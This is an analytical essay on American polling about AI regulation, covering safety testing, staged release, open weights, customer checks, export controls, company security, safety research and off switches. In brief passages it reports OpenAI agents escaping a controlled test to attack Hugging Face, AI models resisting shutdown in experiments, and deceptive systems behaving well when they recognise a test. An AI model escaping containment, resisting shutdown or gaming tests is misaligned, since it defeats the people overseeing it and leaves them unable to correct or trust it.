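Transformer described the package accurately, but then wrote of bipartisan "support for safety mandates and a pre-deployment approval regime", as if respondents had endorsed each separately. A second question in the survey doesn't isolate support for approval either. Respondents preferred the package to a temporary ban on building more powerful systems by 58% to 20%, but most people who dislike approval boards would choose one over a ban. The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over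 Industry Self-Regulation* reports still higher support, 80%, for nearly the same package when voters chose among four approaches. That is a fairer comparison than one against no regulation, but the package still combined approval with the other two policies.

To find out how the board affects support, a pollster could show the full package to a random half of respondents and the package without the board to the rest. The AI Policy Institute unintentionally came close to this in June 2026, when it offered a similar choice without the board and the result was 78% to 8%. The five-point gain over the earlier survey does not show that dropping government approval raised support, because 17 months had passed, the new sample consisted of likely voters, and the new package included guardrails against AI "evading human control". The two surveys' margins of error (±3.5 and ±4.2) also combine to about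 ±5.5 points, so chance alone could produce the difference.

### A power to block

In the Verasight survey, 80% would let the federal government block a risky system, including 45% who strongly support this. Only 6% strongly oppose it. Democrats (83%) and Republicans (80%) again gave similar answers.

However, the question leaves out the hardest part of the decision, because it describes a system already "found" to pose a risk. Respondents were not told who made the finding or how serious the risk had to be, and almost any powerful model poses some risk. In practice, the company would often dispute the finding. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in disagreements between the government and AI companies over safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies, and 35% were not sure. The "not sure" option probably accounts for some of the fall from 80% to 49%,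 but the lower figure is still the better guide to support for the government when a company disputes its judgment.

Such a dispute was under way during the survey. According to *Restore public access to Claude Fable 5* (2026), a petition to the government, an export-control directive of June 12 barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling them for all customers. The petitioners wanted the models back and called the security problem behind the directive narrow, so their account of the government's reasons may be one-sided. But Verasight also says it ran the survey because of a public battle between Anthropic and the government over a new model.

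Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether the model was safe. The government led by 30% to 14%, but 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Four in five people supported a power to block releases in general, but most had no view on a current case that also depended on judging whether a model was safe.

If the petition is right, the directive also went beyond blocking a release by taking away models that customers were already using. A recall hurts people who depend on a model, and Verasight did not ask about that. Anthropic's own policy proposals would let the government "block or recall" dangerous systems.

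### Release in stages

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows why a company might release a model in stages. The model's hacking abilities are useful both to people who repair software and to people who attack it. If defenders get it first, they have some time to fix flaws before attackers can use a similar tool. In September 2026, OpenAI also opened GPT-6 Astra to a restricted set of organisations before other customers.

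Among experts surveyed, 92% agreed with deploying models in stages, but no poll appears to have asked the public whether companies should do this. None of the 35 questions in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey covers staged release.

Support for testing suggests that many people would accept a wait before a model becomes widely available, as does the Quinnipiac result on slower development. But it does not show who they think should have the model during the wait. Some supporters of testing would be glad to see hospitals or software companies get protection early. Others might object to Anthropic or OpenAI deciding which organisations receive a powerful tool. That objection could be common, given that 74% of the Quinnipiac respondents did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Claims Journal.

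Small differences in wording determine whether a testing rule would apply to the first stage of a release. The AI Policy Institute survey described a required review in which companies would submit models before "releasing them to the public". A company could arguably give an unreviewed model to vetted partners and still obey this rule, because those partners are not the public. The drug-style review has the same gap, since it would take place before models can be "widely released". Verasight's independent review would come before "deployment", which could include release to partners. Respondents are very unlikely to have had this distinction in mind, but it would matter a great deal in a law.

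A pollster could easily ask the public directly, by describing a model that can break into common software and asking whether its maker should release it to everyone, to selected defenders first, or to no one. The pollster could also ask whether the company or the government should select the defenders.

### Open weights

A company can't stage access to a model or recall it once it has published the weights. The clearest polling on open weights dates from September 2023. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports a YouGov survey of 1,118 voters, in which 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models and 23% supported it. The other 30% took neither side, a larger share than were unsure about any of the testing proposals in 2026.

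The institute simplified the question because it expected most respondents not to know what a model's "weights" are, and it acknowledges that this made the wording slightly less precise. Still, it is hard to be sure what respondents thought they were opposing. Voters who know "open source" from ordinary software may associate it with free programs that anyone can inspect, rather than with permanently losing control over who uses a model. The 2023 result is best read as a lean towards caution among people who had mostly not considered the matter. It also predates the release of highly capable open models from China, such as DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Those releases may have led some people to see more danger in open weights, and others to see less point in restricting American companies when Chinese ones publish their weights.

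A later question touches on open weights indirectly. In the January 2025 survey by the AI Policy Institute, 63% wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to China and other potential adversaries, and 15% did not. Respondents read that such controls would be hard to enforce "without threatening open source AI models". This is true, because people in China can also download open weights, so a strict export ban would in effect forbid companies to publish the weights of the models it covers. But the warning was half a sentence in a list of objections that also mentioned innovation, small companies and cost. Most respondents were probably thinking about China when they answered, so the 63% should not count as opposition to open weights.

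## Customer checks and security: keeping powerful models from misuse and theft

When a company keeps a model's weights to itself, someone who wants to do harm with the model can either buy access or steal the model. Customer checks guard against dangerous buyers, and model security guards against theft. Pollsters have asked Americans about keeping AI from China since at least 2024, but they seem to have asked little about customer checks.

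### Buying a model and stealing one

Model developers and cloud providers both sell services that a dangerous customer could misuse. A developer sells the use of a finished model while keeping the weights on its own servers. It can read its customers' requests and refuse dangerous ones. A cloud provider, such as Amazon or Google, rents out computers on which a customer can train a model or run one whose weights are public. It usually sees little more than how much computing power a customer uses, so it depends more on knowing who the customer is.

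Thieves who copy a model's weights escape all of these controls. They can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards with further training, and the developer cannot cut them off. To get the weights, they might hack the developer, bribe an employee or tamper with software the developer buys. Stealing a paying customer's password is easier, but it only lets them use the model through that customer's account until somebody notices.

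A company that sells access to anyone with a credit card risks misuse even if its model weights are well guarded, so it needs to check customers' identities. It also needs to protect the weights, because anyone who has a copy can avoid those checks. Identity checks also help protect the model from being copied through purchased access. A customer can put millions of questions to a model and train an imitation on the answers, effectively copying it, and this is easier with many accounts under false names.

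### How a customer check works

Under a rule that the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024, a cloud provider would first check whether a new customer is American or foreign. It would then collect a foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and source of payment, and record the internet addresses from which the customer connects. A company would also have to name the people who own or control it, which would make it harder for a banned buyer to hide behind a new firm.

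The provider then compares these details with documents or independent records until it has good reason to believe them. If it cannot verify the customer, it may refuse to open an account, allow limited use while it makes further checks, or close an existing account. American law already requires it to refuse anyone on a government sanctions list. The provider keeps the records so that investigators can trace an attack to a person. The proposal would also have required providers to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

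A model developer can limit identity checks to customers who want its most capable models. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity before using some of its advanced models through its programming interface. A representative submits a government identity document from a supported country, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. An organisation that fails the check can still use OpenAI's other models. A stricter developer could also ask customers what they want the model for, then refuse those whose stated purpose breaks its rules or suspend those whose requests do not match that purpose.

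These checks burden honest customers. Anyone who stores thousands of passport scans becomes a target for hackers. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users by attacking a contractor. Dissidents and others with good reasons to stay anonymous can no longer do so. The paperwork is harder for a student or a two-person start-up than for a bank, which has staff to handle it. A researcher from an unsupported country may get no access at all.

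A law could spare most small users by requiring checks only above a certain amount of computing power or only for models with dangerous abilities. However, attackers could then divide their work among many small accounts. Checks also confirm a customer's identity but not their intentions, so a criminal with a valid passport and no record will pass. The checks mainly add a risk of getting caught and a way to stop banned customers from signing up again.

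### What the public might think of customer checks

Nearly nine in ten of the experts who rated customer screening in 2023 supported it. No pollster appears to have asked the public about verifying the identity of people who buy access to models or rent computing power, so public support has to be inferred from questions on other topics. Even the AI Policy Institute's long June 2026 survey has no question on it.

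The closest question that mentions identity is about websites, not AI. Digital Citizens Alliance, a group that campaigns against online crime, asked about "know your business customer" rules for companies that provide technical services to websites. Its *DCA Peddling For Profit Poll* found that 82% of Americans supported "requiring companies to check and verify the identity of foreign business websites" and only about 4% were opposed. Strong supporters made up 60% of all respondents. This suggests that people do not object to identity checks in principle. But respondents had just read that the rule would not apply to consumers who set up blogs or other personal sites, so they were approving a check on foreign businesses that they would never have to undergo themselves. They also saw protection from scammers and thieves as its biggest benefit. A rule that required them to upload a driving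 licence to use a chatbot could be much less popular.

The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey* covers a more closely related technology. It asked whether Congress should restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing, and 61% were in favour, 10% would let the companies keep their access and 30% did not know. The survey is dated only May 3, but the year is almost certainly 2024. Its question refers to chip controls that the Biden administration brought in "last year", and the administration issued such controls in October 2022 and October 2023. That leaves 2023 or 2024, and the institute did not start publishing polls until the summer of 2023.

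Respondents read arguments on both sides. Supporters said that Chinese companies could get around the chip controls by renting the same computing power from Google or Amazon. Opponents warned that a restriction would speed up China's own chip industry and damage business relationships. Neither side mentioned privacy or the burden on other customers, the main objections to customer checks.

Republicans favoured the restriction by 76% to 8% and Democrats by 49% to 12%, but this gap may be misleading. The survey had 1,053 respondents and a reported margin of error of ±4.9 points, which means weighting made it only about as precise as a simple random sample of 400. The Republicans sampled were also unusually wary of AI in general. Among them, 76% thought it would be good to stop or significantly slow AI progress, compared with 43% of Democrats. In the institute's June 2026 survey, however, Democrats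 were more concerned than Republicans.

Another question in the May 2024 survey asked which goal of AI policy mattered more, and 66% chose "keeping dangerous models out of the hands of bad actors" while 19% chose providing the benefits of AI to everyone. The question named no country, and "bad actors" includes American criminals as well as foreign governments, so the desire to restrict access is not only about China. The wording is lopsided, though, since few people would want bad actors to have dangerous models. The same respondents opposed open-sourcing powerful models by 56% to 15%. Once a model's weights are open, customer checks and protection against theft are pointless for that model.

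Together, these results make it likely that most Americans would accept identity checks on foreign companies that rent large amounts of computing power. They provide very little evidence about whether Americans would accept checks on ordinary American users.

### Keeping AI from a rival country

The institute has polled much more often on keeping American AI from China and other adversaries. *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 18, 2026 survey of 1,023 likely voters about three bills on the export of advanced chips and the machines that make them. TIME published results from a survey of 1,040 Americans that the institute ran in late June 2024. The table lists these with the institute's other polls on the subject.

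| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Restrict Chinese companies' access to U.S. cloud computing | 61% | 10% | 49% | 76% |
| May 2024 | Make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries | 64% | 13% | 60% | 76% |
| June 2024 | Same ban on exporting models | 63% | 14% | 59% | 73% |
| January 2025 | Same ban on exporting models | 63% | 15% | 62% | 66% |
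| June 2026 | Export controls on AI software and hardware | 64% | 16% | 61% | 72% |
| June 2026 | AI OVERWATCH Act: stronger congressional oversight of chip and technology exports | 66% | 13% | 63% | 72% |
| June 2026 | MATCH Act: make allies match U.S. controls on chipmaking equipment | 63% | 14% | 59% | 77% |
| June 2026 | Chip Security Act: make chip exporters add security checks and report diversion | 60% | 15% | 57% | 68% |

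Support has stayed between 60% and 66% over two years. The institute ran all of these polls, but another survey found similar views. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that is sceptical of free trade, surveyed 1,000 Americans with YouGov in May 2026 and found widespread opposition to exporting advanced AI chips to China. Respondents were otherwise divided about China, and 59% thought opening up trade with it had been mostly positive. Their opposition to chip exports therefore probably does not come from a general wish to cut economic ties.

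None of the eight proposals is a customer check. Suppose an American fraudster and a Chinese hospital both want to rent computers from Amazon. A ban on Chinese customers would stop only the hospital. Identity checks alone would let both of them rent once they had proved who they were, though the fraudster would risk being found by the police. Someone who sees AI mainly as a contest between countries might want the ban without the checks, while someone who worries about crime might want the checks without the ban.

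Of the three bills, the Chip Security Act is the closest to customer checks because it would require exporters to look for signs that chips were going to banned countries or users. It was slightly less popular than the other two. The difference is too small to show that people dislike checks, but there is also no sign that adding them makes a restriction more popular.

Enforcing a ban on one country's customers requires some checking of everyone else, because a Chinese company can rent computers through a subsidiary in Singapore or an American middleman. This checking can be difficult. When a June 2026 directive barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Anthropic disabled them for everybody, possibly because it couldn't reliably tell which customers were foreign. People who support restrictions on China are in effect supporting a good deal of identity checking, but no pollster has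 told them so, and some might change their minds if one did.

Support also depends on the alternative. In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute asked which of two approaches people preferred for keeping America's lead over China. Export controls and security requirements were preferred by 45%, subsidies and lighter regulation by 25%, and 30% were not sure. The 45% is well below the 63% who supported an export ban in the same survey.

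The AI Policy Institute has also repeatedly asked whether it matters more to keep powerful AI from America's enemies or to give developers the freedom to innovate. In January 2025, 52% chose keeping it from enemies. The share was 69% among voters in competitive House districts in January 2026, and 71% in the institute's national survey of June 10–11, 2026. Much of this rise could be due to changes in the survey rather than greater concern about security. By June 2026, the institute had added "maintaining America's strategic advantage" to the first option, which gives people a second reason to choose it, and had switched to surveying likely voters.

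People can want to keep AI from China without wanting to race China to build it. In TIME's poll, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach that would prevent the release of tools terrorists and foreign adversaries could use, rather than moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in AP-NORC's September 2026 survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly under half said the same about competing with countries like China. Politicians who cite support for export controls as a reason to speed up American AI are probably misreading that support.

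### Security at the companies

Polls have asked more directly about security at AI companies. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters whether developers of powerful models should have to "implement strong cybersecurity protections" to keep foreign governments from getting their technology. Respondents read that this would protect American innovation and national security, but could be costly for companies and slow development. The requirement was supported by 70% and opposed by 14%, with 17% not sure. Support was 74% among independents, 71% among Republicans and 65% among Democrats. The poll included roughly 350 Republicans and 350 Democrats, so the gap between them could easily be due to chance.

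Age made a bigger difference, as it did for mandatory testing. Support rose from 53% among voters under 35 to 79% among those 65 and over.

The institute had asked about mandatory cybersecurity standards twice in its January 2025 survey. Without any arguments, 68% were in favour and 9% against. After reading the case for such rules and the objection that they would be burdensome and deter innovation, 64% sided with the supporters and 15% with the opponents, so the objection had only a small effect. The June 2026 question also included arguments, so its 70% should be compared with the 64%. Chance or the switch to likely voters could explain that difference, so there is no good evidence that support grew.

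The bigger uncertainty is how much security people have in mind. Experts in 2023 called for military-grade protection, which might involve vetting staff, keeping the weights on isolated computers and letting very few researchers work with them directly. That would be expensive and would slow the company's own research. But someone could answer yes to "strong cybersecurity protections" while thinking of better passwords and regular software updates. The polls show that voters want the law to require security, but not how much inconvenience or delay they would accept for it. TIME reported in 2024 that a majority wanted more stringent security practices at AI companies and that voters worried about China stealing the most powerful models, but these findings have the same limitation.

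Whistleblower protection is relevant to security because employees can often see how well a company guards its models, while outsiders rarely can. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would bar AI companies from retaliating against employees who report safety risks or legal violations to the government, and would override non-disclosure agreements that stop them from speaking out. In the June 2026 survey, 69% supported the bill, 14% opposed it and 17% were not sure.

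Respondents had read the opponents' warning that employees might leak proprietary information "under the guise of safety concerns", an objection that sets whistleblowing against security. Most voters were evidently not persuaded, perhaps because the bill protects reports to the government and not publication. Support was almost the same among Republicans (70%) and Democrats (68%), which may be partly because the question called the bill bipartisan and named a Republican and a Democratic senator as its sponsors. Among voters under 35, only 51% were in favour and 29% were against.

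### Since the attack on Hugging Face

The polls on cloud access, exports, company security and whistleblowers all predate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test. Neither company knew about the attack at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*, a report on a Reuters/Ipsos poll. Nobody had bought or stolen the model, so neither customer checks nor better protection of the weights would have stopped the attack. It happened because the test did not contain the agents. People now asked about "AI security" may think of this kind of failure, while the June question was about theft by foreign governments.

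No pollster appears to have repeated the June question on cybersecurity requirements since the attack, so there is no way to tell whether support for them has changed. Opinion has moved little on broader questions that pollsters did repeat. In September, 53% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, close to its March result. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on October 5, 62% of voters said that AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that the share was roughly the same in August 2025.

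Two other measures rose, but neither is strong evidence that the attack changed opinion. The Straits Times reports that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, so a three-point change could be chance, and people had already had some time to hear about the attack by August. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, but much else happened during that period.

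More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) than of it eliminating many jobs (65%) or causing human extinction (33%) in an autumn ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Without an earlier result for comparison, it is unclear how much of the worry about hacking comes from the attack.

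One reason opinion did not move further may be that many people had not heard of the Hugging Face attack. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, ran focus groups with conservatives and liberals in late July and again in August (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In July, participants supported six policies, including government testing, a "kill switch" and stronger chip export controls, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Warnings from the heads of AI companies did not convince conservatives that a catastrophe was plausible. In August, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of the attack, and participants found the danger much more believable. Most of them had not heard of the attack before, although it had happened several weeks earlier.

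This is weak evidence, because the groups were small and were meant to find effective arguments for regulation. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, and no group in August heard the old version. Still, the results fit the national polls. If most people had not heard about the attack, it could hardly have changed their minds, and if most already supported the policies, hearing about it may have given them a stronger reason without adding many supporters.

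Even after an attack by autonomous agents, 52% of respondents to a September Quinnipiac poll were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Customer checks and protection against theft both address the danger of human misuse.

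## Safety research and proof of control

Alignment research deals with a different danger, that AI systems act against the wishes of the people who build and use them. Someone who wants more of this research might want the government to pay for it, or to set up a public body to do or commission it. They might also want a rule that companies may not build more powerful systems until research shows that people can control them. Someone could support either the spending or the rule without the other. For example, a taxpayer might favour the rule but think AI companies should pay for the research.

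### Public money

No American or British pollster appears to have asked the public how much the government should spend on AI safety research, or what it should give up to pay for it. There also seems to be no poll on how much companies should spend, although OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of its computing power to safety research would be an obvious example to ask about.

The closest question is in the AI Policy Institute's January 2025 survey. Respondents read that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that then housed the US AI Safety Institute, was "strapped for federal funding". Some policymakers wanted an independent foundation that could raise money from companies and philanthropists to support the agency's work. Of the respondents, 43% supported the idea, 18% opposed it and 39% were not sure.

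The result is very weak evidence of support for or opposition to public spending, because the foundation would have spared taxpayers the cost. Some opponents may have wanted more federal money for NIST and disliked the idea of AI companies funding an agency that tests their products. A better question would include a sum and its source, either higher taxes or money taken from other research.

### A public body

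In the same survey, 56% wanted Congress to authorise the AI Safety Institute in law so that it would survive a change of administration, while 12% were opposed and 32% were not sure. The next question was about a broader bill that would also set up testing facilities at government laboratories, fund prizes for AI breakthroughs, share datasets with researchers and promote international collaboration. This is closer to a body that does and commissions research, but support was lower, at 47%, with 16% opposed and 38% not sure. The results don't show which addition put people off. The prizes were for AI breakthroughs in general, so some respondents may have seen the bill as a subsidy for the industry.

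The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that in June 2026, 64% of likely voters wanted Congress to authorise the renamed office, 17% were opposed and 20% were not sure. Respondents had read the objection that the office could create needless bureaucracy and give the government too much influence over the industry. The question described an office that evaluates models for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, so the 64% supported a permanent testing office, which is different from a public laboratory that works out how to make AI controllable.

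### Waiting until companies can show control

Support was much higher for a rule about control. In June 2026, 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should hold off building AI "smarter than humans" until they have shown they can control it. Only 8% disagreed, and 10% were not sure. Democrats (84%) and Republicans (83%) agreed at nearly the same rate.

Part of this probably comes from people's tendency to agree with survey statements, since respondents could only agree, disagree or say they were not sure. The statement also doesn't specify who would judge the demonstration or what would count as one. A company might consider a month of successful tests enough, while a regulator might want evidence that the system would stay under control in situations nobody had tested. "Smarter than humans" is vague too, because AI systems already outperform people at some tasks but not others.

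The same survey included a stricter version of the rule, which would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until more research had proved them safe. Likely voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. But when the alternative was mandatory safety measures and security standards, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% as more a rejection of no regulation than a call for prohibition, and the second result supports this interpretation.

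Since 82% of voters agreed with waiting for control and 66% preferred standards to a ban, at least 48% gave both answers. These answers can be consistent. The ban would apply immediately to anything more powerful than current systems, whereas the statement about waiting for control covers only AI smarter than humans, which many people may think is years away. The standards would also require companies to stop their models from "evading human control", and some voters may have considered that sufficient proof. A politician who cites the 82% as support for an immediate halt is therefore misreading the views of about half the electorate.

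In a September 2026 poll for Politico, Public First asked a simpler question about a pause. It surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, including Britain and the United States. According to IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the poll, between 45% and 51% in each country wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI, while 31% to 40% wanted to continue because they expected large benefits for humanity. Americans who voted for Trump in 2024 were almost evenly split, at 44% to 40%. Support may be lower than in the American survey because respondents had to weigh a pause against those benefits, rather than just agree or disagree with a statement about control.

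### A guaranteed off switch

The most popular idea in the June survey was a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. Likely voters agreed by 86% to 6%, with 9% not sure. Agreement was lower among people under 35, at 74%.

The question did not name a mechanism, as the AI Policy Institute acknowledges. Its report on the survey distinguishes three layers of control:

- Upstream controls limit access to the specialised chips needed to train and run powerful models. For example, a government could license who may use the chips, or require the chips to verify what they are and how they are set up.
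- Midstream controls act on a model already in use. Its developer can cut off customers' access, remove a dangerous ability or make smaller corrections.
- Downstream controls act on the data centre, by cutting its electricity or network connection or by physically securing the building.

None of these measures guarantees much on its own. Midstream controls do not reach copies of published or stolen weights. Cutting the power to a data centre works only if somebody knows where the model is running, and it would also cut off everyone else using that building. Even a working switch disrupts the people who use the model, as Anthropic's customers found when the company disabled two models after the June directive. Respondents were not asked whether a company or the government should control the switch, or what should happen to hospitals and businesses that depend on the model.

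Some AI systems may also resist shutdown, as models did in the experiments that prompted the question. The AI Policy Institute notes that researchers considered reliable shutdown an unsolved problem even before the current generation of AI. If so, a law based on a literal reading of "guaranteed" might block the most powerful systems until researchers solved the problem. In practice, this would be close to the temporary ban that only 21% preferred to safety standards.

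### Why more people are unsure about institutions

Few people were unsure about the off switch or proof of control, but many were unsure about the public bodies that might work on them. The table compares these questions with two others from the same surveys.

| Question | Date | Format | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch | June 2026 | Agree or disagree | 9% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies show control | June 2026 | Agree or disagree | 10% |
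| Mandatory safety tests before release | June 2026 | Support or oppose, after arguments | 16% |
| Authorise the federal testing office | June 2026 | Support or oppose, after arguments | 20% |
| Mandatory cybersecurity standards | January 2025 | Support or oppose, no arguments | 23% |
| Authorise the AI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Support or oppose, no arguments | 32% |
| Broader bill on the AI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Support or oppose, no arguments | 38% |
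| Foundation to support NIST | January 2025 | Support or oppose, no arguments | 39% |

The June results are weak evidence that institutions confuse people. Between 15% and 20% of respondents were unsure about each of the eight proposals presented with arguments, whether or not it concerned an institution. The format therefore probably explains most of the difference in uncertainty between these proposals and the off switch.

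The January results are better evidence because the four questions in the table had the same format. The share of people who were unsure was 9 to 16 points higher on the questions about institutions than on the question about cybersecurity standards. The most likely reason is that most people have some idea of what cybersecurity is, while far fewer have heard of NIST. But the survey did not ask what people had heard of, and someone who knows NIST well could still be unsure whether private donors should fund it.

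The unsure share on the testing office fell from 32% to 20% between the surveys, but this is not good evidence that the office became much better known. On the choice between a temporary ban and no regulation, where the wording barely changed, the unsure share fell even more, from 34% to 19%. The switch to likely voters, who tend to follow politics more closely, may explain much of both drops.

### How much priority researchers want

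Many AI researchers also want more safety research. In 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. About 70% thought that AI safety research should have higher priority, according to DailyAI.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports an earlier survey in which 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted AI safety to have more priority, compared with 47% in 2016. Most of the increase therefore seems to have come before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, although its size is uncertain because the surveys used different samples. Among local officials, by contrast, support for regulation was much higher after the release than before.

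The question in the 2021 paper had a broad definition of safety, which included making AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what its operator intends. A researcher who only wanted fewer mistakes in medical scans could answer "more" without worrying about loss of control. Respondents also compared the ideal priority with the priority "today", so someone who saw safety research grow for years could keep giving the same answer. They did not have to say what should get less money or attention in return.

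People can want more safety research without wanting AI development to wait for its results. Researchers in the 2023 survey disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity. One argument for doing the research first is that AI systems may soon do most research and development, including on AI, and could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Safety researchers would then have little time to catch up. In *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 29% of the 299 researchers who assessed the argument for such an acceleration thought it was likely to be broadly correct.

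The 2024 round of AI Impacts' survey, published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, suggests that worry has grown. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Only about a tenth of those invited replied. The survey probably also under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts samples from.

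Not all AI researchers are experts on safety, either. Respondents in the 2021 paper reported moderate familiarity with the subject on average. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to core safety concepts, though they were highly skilled in machine learning. Researchers' support for more safety research is good evidence that the field takes the subject seriously, but it doesn't show which projects should be funded.

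### Which research specialists would fund

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sets out research topics that a broad group of specialists agreed on. Its organisers drew proposals mainly from the International AI Safety Report and revised them over several rounds of comments from conference participants, who included academics, AI developers and government representatives. This is a sensible way to find topics that few specialists object to. But the paper does not rank the topics, so it is less useful to a funder who can afford only some of them.

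*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) ranks research areas by "promise". Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of the 515 invited researchers rated some of 105 areas from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. The promise score is the product of the two average ratings, with a maximum of 25. The table shows the five highest-scoring areas, with the number of ratings in brackets.

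| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of being tested | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
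| Testing hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The exact order means very little. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its score would have dropped to 19.8 and it would have come third. The result for monitoring agents is the most reliable because it has the most ratings. The researchers rated areas they had expertise in, and many had written papers cited as examples of those areas, so they may have overrated their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as only directional.

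The broader pattern is more credible. Six of the ten most promising areas involve better tests for dangerous abilities, which is similar to the federal testing office's existing work. Experts rated another eight areas as highly important but did not expect $10 million over two years to achieve much in them. These include security problems, such as protecting the cryptographic keys to a model's weights, and research into what happens inside a model, such as how to find out what it knows when its answers may be misleading.

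That last kind of research would probably be needed to demonstrate control of an AI smarter than humans, because a deceptive system could behave well whenever it recognised a test. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, two-to-five-year programmes for the security work, and think that understanding models will probably also take more money and several years. The 82% of voters who want companies to demonstrate control are therefore asking for something that may be expensive and slow. Pollsters have not yet asked them how much they would pay or how long they would wait.

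## How wording, answer options and samples move the percentages

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The institute calls the questions "framings" and concludes that support persists across them. But the questions also describe different policies, from tests by government experts to mandatory security standards, so it is unclear how much of the 19-point range comes from the wording rather than the policies. Separating the two effects would require questions that differ in only one respect.

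### What a ban is up against

The survey comes closest to this where it offered three policies in pairs: mandatory safety and security standards, no regulation, and the temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's. The table gives the AI Policy Institute's published results.

| Pair | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% to 21% | 13% |
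| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 19% |

The ban's share fell from 63% to 21%, although its description was almost identical both times. This could happen without anyone changing their mind, because a voter who likes standards best and no regulation least will choose the ban over no regulation but standards over the ban.

Every respondent seems to have answered all three questions, so at most 21% can have chosen the ban both times. At least two-thirds of the ban's apparent supporters (42 of 63 percentage points) therefore chose standards, or were not sure, once standards were available.

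"Support for a ban" can mean that a ban is people's first choice, or only that they prefer it to the one alternative they were shown. A ban was clearly the first choice of no more than 21% of these voters, while 63% preferred one to no regulation. The 21% is the better guide for lawmakers if a bill on standards has a chance of passing, while the 63% becomes relevant if every other bill has failed and the choice is between a ban and nothing.

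The order of the questions may also have mattered. Fox News (2026) warns in its polling notes that wording and order can influence results, in addition to sampling error. Before the questions about the ban, the institute's respondents had read several times that AI might help someone make bioweapons, and had answered a question that mentioned "a serious risk of losing control". This may have made the option of having no regulation look worse. But it can't explain why the ban did so much worse against standards than against no regulation, because those two questions came one after the other.

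### A data centre with and without AI rules

The survey repeated this comparison with data centres. When respondents chose between no new data centres in their community and data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to keep them out and 21% would allow them. When the alternative was data centres whose AI systems had to follow "guardrails", 38% wanted to keep them out and 47% chose the regulated ones. Opposition fell by 19 points among Democrats, 20 among Republicans and 18 among independents.

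About a third of the opposition seems to have been to unregulated AI rather than to the data centre itself. But the guardrails could include safety requirements, transparency rules and retraining for workers, and the survey does not show which of these changed people's answers. None of them would lower electricity prices, which Claims Journal names as a driver of the backlash against data centres. Town councils also can't usually write safety rules for AI models, so few local officials could offer the most popular option.

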